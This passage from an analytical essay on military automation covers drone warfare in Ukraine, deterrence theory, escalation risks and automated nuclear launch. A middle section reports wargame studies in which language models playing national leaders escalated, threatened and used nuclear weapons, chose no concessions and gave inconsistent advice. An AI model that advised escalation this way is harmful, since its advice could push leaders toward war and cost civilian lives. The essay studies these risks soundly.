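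Centralised command may affect how quickly a technology spreads once leaders have chosen it. In 2024 the Russian defence ministry set up Rubikon, an organisation that develops drone tactics and trains other units. A central body can order units to adopt a successful method, and Russia also got better terms on optical fibre by buying in bulk. Ukraine's competing units and companies can try more ideas at once, but may take longer to agree on one. These advantages come from how each side is organised, and they apply as much to remotely piloted drones as to autonomous ones.

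Comparing Russia and Ukraine cannot separate all these causes, because the two countries differ in population, industry, foreign help and access to computer chips, and they copy each other's weapons within months. Ukraine also publishes more about its AI drones, partly because its companies want customers and its government wants foreign support. Some of the apparent gap between the countries may therefore reflect how much each one publicizes.

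The Wagner mutiny is more useful evidence because it shows how Russia's leaders reacted when armed men turned on them. In June 2023 the mercenary group seized the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. President Putin then told its fighters to sign contracts with the defence ministry, go home or leave for Belarus. Within days the head of the National Guard, a separate force that answers to the president, announced that it would receive tanks and other heavy weapons. Putin's government had responded to disloyal soldiers by strengthening a rival force of soldiers. No machine could have guarded Moscow in 2023, so Putin may choose differently if one becomes available.

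## Whether battlefield gains become strategic gains

Even if automation lets a force react sooner, hit with more of its weapons, and plan a day's strikes in an hour, as its advocates promise, the government still has to turn those gains into a political result, such as deterring an attack or ending a war on good terms. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, expects better and faster decision-making to "prove to be decisive". She describes how the faster side could close off its opponent's options, but gives no example of a war or experiment in which this happened.

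A government can use threats to deter an attack or to make an opponent change its behaviour. The second use, called compellence, is much harder. Weiss (2025), in *How Coercive Diplomacy Works*, puts the historical success rate of compellence at 35 per cent. States that attempt it are often stronger than their targets, so being able to win battles is not enough to make it succeed.

### How long a lead lasts

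An advantage that depends on cheap equipment may not outlast the war. Russia and Ukraine have copied each other's drones within about a year, and often sooner. Such weapons also spread to countries at peace. Simmons-Edler and colleagues reported in 2024 that 16 countries had at least 24 models of loitering munitions, drones that circle an area until they find a target. Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition, tracked its targets with a computing module from the American company Nvidia. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think nobody can stop this spread, partly because many of the same algorithms are used in civilian robots, navigation and facial recognition.

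Some benefits of automation are harder to copy than others. A rival can buy guidance modules for its drones, but a system that helps a headquarters plan operations needs large stores of data, advanced chips and staff who know how to use it. A lead in automated planning should therefore last longer than a lead in drones.

Enemy copying matters more the longer a government needs its lead to last. Suppose automation lets an army advance 10 km a month until the enemy catches up after a year. The army would reach an objective 50 km away in five months, before the enemy caught up. If the objective were 300 km away, the army would advance 120 km in that year and then have to fight for the remaining 180 km without an advantage.

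A lead that will soon disappear is also a reason to attack early. *Blood and robots* (Gartzke 2019) explains that a state that is growing stronger cannot reliably promise to keep a bargain it made while it was weak. Suppose two states dispute a province worth 100 to each, and each would lose 15 by fighting a war. The state with better drones would win 70 per cent of the time, so fighting is worth 55 to it. In two years its rival will have the same drones, and the likely settlement will be an even split, worth 50, so the state with better drones does better by attacking now. Both states would prefer a permanent deal that split the province 70 to 30, since war is worth only 15 to the rival. But the rival would want to renegotiate as soon as it caught up.

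### Faults that every copy shares

An opponent who cannot match an automated force may attack its data and sensors instead. In *Swords and Shields*, Kallenborn notes that stickers on a stop sign have fooled a self-driving car. He hopes that military systems will combine several kinds of sensor, which would make them harder to deceive, but he warns that in an extreme case an enemy could make them fire on their own side. Machines also fail without enemy interference. The Uran-9, an armed ground robot that Russia tested in Syria, struggled to spot enemies more than 2 km away and could not use its sensors or weapons while moving.

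People rarely all make the same mistake at the same moment, but drones that run the same software can. Suppose each of 1,000 drones has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the commander loses about 50 drones and almost never more than 80. If all the drones run the same software, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the enemy has found a fatal flaw in it, the average loss is still 50, but the commander loses either none or all 1,000.

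This risk weakens deterrence even if no flaw exists, because an opponent who believes he has found one may attack, and the owner cannot easily correct him without revealing how the software works. Simmons-Edler and colleagues draw on a related argument by the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, who doubts that military dominance brings stability when it depends on technology that needs a scarce resource. For autonomous weapons, the scarce resources are chips, data and expertise.

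A force can limit the damage by using different software in different units and training soldiers to fight without it. Both measures use up some of the money and labour that automation was supposed to save.

### When both sides automate

If both sides automate equally well, the gains may cancel out. In Lanchester's model of combat, doubling the rate at which each side destroys the other's units halves the length of the battle but does not change who wins or how many units the winner has left. A shorter battle can still favour one side, such as an invader that wants to finish before the defender's allies arrive.

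Kallenborn finds that automation could help both attackers and defenders. Swarms of cheap drones could overwhelm air defences and clear the way for crewed aircraft, but software also improves those defences. Uncrewed convoys could supply an advancing army, although they might respond badly to an ambush. He expects unreliable machines to help the defender, who can more easily control the surroundings to confuse the attacker. Defensive weapons may also be cheaper, because they don't have to travel.

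In Ukraine, drones have inflicted losses on whichever army had to move supplies along exposed roads. They helped Russia drive Ukrainian troops out of Kursk, and they now threaten Russian convoys. Attackers usually have to move more than defenders do, so this is some evidence that small drones favour defence on land. We can infer little from it about missiles or submarines.

Nuclear weapons are an exception, because a state that fears losing them may act early. A rival's software could cause that fear without finding every submarine or missile. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND, an American research institute, thought better intelligence analysis could be enough to cause it.

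### When machines react before leaders can

Weapons that return fire automatically could turn one mistaken shot into a battle before either government hears about it. Suppose two fleets watch each other during a crisis and have 50 close encounters a day. If one encounter in 10,000 leads to a mistaken shot, the chance of at least one such shot in 100 days is 39 per cent. An officer who has to approve return fire can first ask what happened. If both fleets instead return fire automatically within five seconds, they will fire a dozen times between them in the first minute, while a call between the two countries' leaders might take an hour to arrange.

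RAND explored this danger in a wargame about a conventional conflict in which both people and machines made decisions. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues, reports that players changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve, and that the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. The two results may be connected, since switching a weapon to automatic gives up a chance to stop, which is partly why the signal is convincing and also why it is dangerous.

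Wong and her colleagues concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, although players did not necessarily see a switch to uncrewed systems as a weaker commitment. They also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. Software has become much better at interpreting language since 2020, so that prediction may be out of date. The problem of speed remains, because people need time to confer however good the software is.

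Governments could avoid some of this danger by keeping automatic modes off. The Belfer Center at Harvard expects senior American policymakers to limit the use of autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, because of the risk of escalation and because advanced AI models are hard to understand. The United States would then give up the weapons' speed advantage in the kind of crisis it bought them for.

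### Crisis games with language models

Software can also affect a crisis through the advice it gives leaders. In 2024 researchers had five language models make decisions for countries in a simulation. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons, according to a brief from Stanford HAI, an AI research institute. The most aggressive model was the only one that had not been trained with human feedback to follow people's instructions.

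*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, in which an AI weapon set to fire automatically misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered their choices. Both studies used models now several generations old, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

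Newer models also escalated in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players announced an intention and then separately chose an action from a list that ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war. At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. Depending on the model, players used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of their games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

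Full nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the rules occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident. The rules may also help explain the lack of concessions, because every game ended with a winner. A real leader might accept a poor settlement to avoid nuclear war, but in these games that could count as a defeat.

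Payne's results on deadlines matter most for the argument about speed. GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one. If deadlines made no difference, a record this lopsided would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 also used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but in only 17 per cent of the others. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could have caused the differences. If time pressure did cause them, a headquarters that tested its software in calm conditions could get very different advice in a crisis.

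A much larger test found that models rarely recommended using nuclear weapons. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In a crisis, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. Nuclear threats and use together made up 8 to 23 per cent of the answers, depending on the model. The difference from Payne's results suggests that a model's behaviour depends heavily on whether it answers one question or fights a long contest against an opponent.

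The answers were also inconsistent. Each model answered every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff that asked only once would not know that it could easily have received different advice. Jensen and colleagues did not put the same questions to human experts, so the test cannot show whether people would have been more consistent. The test also left out options such as consulting allies or sending a private message.

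Such games are better for finding out how a crisis could go wrong than for measuring how likely that is. According to War on the Rocks, organisers usually run only a few games, cannot control most of the variables, and have players who are more inclined to act than real officials are. Much of the games' value comes from learning why players made their choices. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong likewise describes a good game as one that leads people to ideas they had not thought of.

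Some researchers are trying to make crisis games more rigorous. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes games run in 2023 as a randomised trial, which varied what experienced officials knew about a rival's use of AI. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes a test of whether AI can play a realistic Russia in an Arctic conflict with NATO. If it can, organisers could repeat one crisis hundreds of times with and without human approval, but they would learn how the model responds rather than how Russian leaders would.

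### Threats that cost less to carry out

A state that can fight with machines can carry out its threats more easily, but those threats reveal less about its determination. Gartzke starts from the idea that war is wasteful, so both sides would usually do better to agree on the eventual settlement without fighting. They may fight when they disagree about who would win or how much each side would endure, and the fighting settles the disagreement. A battle between machines shows which side has the better machines, but not how much either side would endure.

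Suppose a state threatens force, and its opponent does not know how much the state values winning. A determined state would gain 10 from winning, and a half-hearted one would gain 2. Either would lose 5 by fighting with soldiers and 1 by fighting with machines.

| | Gain from winning | Net gain with soldiers | Net gain with machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determined state | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Half-hearted state | 2 | −3 | 1 |

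Sending soldiers proves that a state cares about the outcome, because a state that cared little would not send them. A state would send machines in either case, so its threat to send them is easy to believe, but the opponent still doesn't know what it would do if it suffered heavy losses. The opponent therefore has a reason to inflict heavy losses and see whether the state gives up.

Gartzke therefore expects automated conflicts to be more frequent and less decisive. He also expects more attacks on civilians, because destroying machines does not hurt a society enough to make it give in. A war without human combatants has never happened, so this part of his argument is a prediction from theory. His closest real examples are American drone campaigns in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen, where only one side's fighters were at risk.

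*Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* reaches a more favourable conclusion than Gartzke does for strong states that face weak ones. With autonomous weapons, a strong state can make a believable threat without a tripwire, a small force stationed where an attack would kill its members and draw their country into the war. The weapons change little between equally strong states, because each side can still inflict heavy damage and must put people at risk to prove its resolve. The two views differ over whether the weaker side can find another way to harm the stronger one. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think it could, through terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians.

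Fighting at low cost can show that a state is able to keep fighting. A state willing to spend 60 units on a dispute can fight for 12 months at 5 units a month, or for five years at 1 unit a month. *Cheap fights, credible threats* makes this case for armed drones and adds that the near certainty of precise punishment may wear an opponent down. The 259 foreign military officers it surveyed rated costly signals as less credible than theorists had assumed. This is a serious challenge to Gartzke, but the officers were giving opinions, not deciding whether to yield to a real threat.

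The signals a machine sends may matter as much as its cost. In NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a team playing China faced two versions of the US National Security Council, one human and one AI. The AI council signalled that it wanted to minimise confrontation, and the team attacked the Taiwanese islands of Kinmen and Matsu in preparation for an invasion. The human council seemed readier to use force, and the team backed down. The players on the Chinese side were American, so they may have responded as Americans would. The result shows that restraint can be dangerous, whereas models in the other 2024 games tended to be too aggressive.

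Automation could also make an otherwise unbelievable nuclear threat more convincing. In a War on the Rocks scenario, Russia invades Estonia or Poland and threatens nuclear war if NATO intervenes. NATO might doubt that a Russian leader would give an order that could lead to his own destruction, but it could not count on his hesitation if a computer controlled the launch. Survey experiments with British members of parliament and the public suggest that this could work in limited circumstances. Automating the launch would also create a risk of accidental war. A system with a 0.5 per cent chance of a mistaken launch each year has almost a 10 per cent chance of one over 20 years. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of launch decisions.

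### Whether robots make governments readier to fight

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation submitted in 2023, uses a game-theoretic model of two major powers in a confrontation over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the attacker's chances of winning, lowering the economic cost of the war or raising the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is certain.

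An invented example shows how lower losses for the attacker could defeat deterrence. Suppose conquering the third country is worth 10 to the attacker and his losses in the war equal 4. He succeeds 90 per cent of the time if the United States stays out and 30 per cent if it intervenes. On average, attacking is then worth 5 to him if the United States stays out and −1 if it intervenes, so he holds back only if he thinks the chance of intervention is above 83 per cent. If machines reduce his losses to 2, those values rise to 7 and 1, and he attacks even if he is certain that the United States will intervene.

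The dissertation recommends that the United States respond by improving its chances of winning and making mobilisation cheaper, rather than by making the fighting itself cheaper. If better American technology in the example cuts the attacker's chance of success against intervention from 30 to 10 per cent, attacking is worth −1 to him if the United States intervenes. He then holds back again if he thinks the chance of intervention is above 88 per cent. Cheaper mobilisation helps to convince him that intervention is that likely.

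The dissertation also tested whether the Russian public would be more willing to support a military intervention if robots took part. The use of robots made no significant difference, and moral arguments had the most influence. This is evidence against the common claim that voters accept wars more easily when machines do the fighting. But it concerns one proposed scenario in one country, and some Russians may have been reluctant to answer frankly.

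### How automation could deter

The best case for automation as a deterrent is a small state that has to delay an invader until help arrives. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, wants to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" for a month to buy time for everything else, according to the Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026). If Taiwan could hold out for only 10 days and help would take 21, drones that let it hold out for 30 could save it, even if they sank only a small part of the invasion fleet. China can copy the drones, but it would still have to carry an army across open water.

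Such a defence also suits a state short of soldiers, because it can prepare many of the weapons in peacetime. Underwater drones are cheap and expendable and put fewer people at risk, although the Atlantic Council notes that they lack the speed, endurance and firepower of crewed submarines. The drones are also harder to trace to their owner, which may help both governments avoid escalation after an attack. However, they can deter an enemy only if it knows about them.

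Drones that can stop a landing may be of little use against a blockade, which the Belfer Center considers China's most likely strategy. The center also judged that the fully autonomous weapons planned for Taiwan's defence were at least five years from being ready. Simpler drones could slow an invasion in the meantime.

Automatic defences can also give leaders more time. If a ship's guns stop the first missiles, its government does not have to decide at once whether to bomb the launchers. Annett wants machines to handle tasks that need speed while people keep direct control of decisions that commit a country to escalation. This division would preserve much of automation's advantage in missile defence, as long as the automatic weapons fired only at incoming missiles, not at the launchers.

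Losing a machine also creates less pressure for revenge than losing a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved a strike in response and then called it off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But the absence of a crew may also have made Iran more willing to shoot. An Iranian commander said his forces could have hit an American patrol aircraft flying nearby with 35 people on board, but chose not to.
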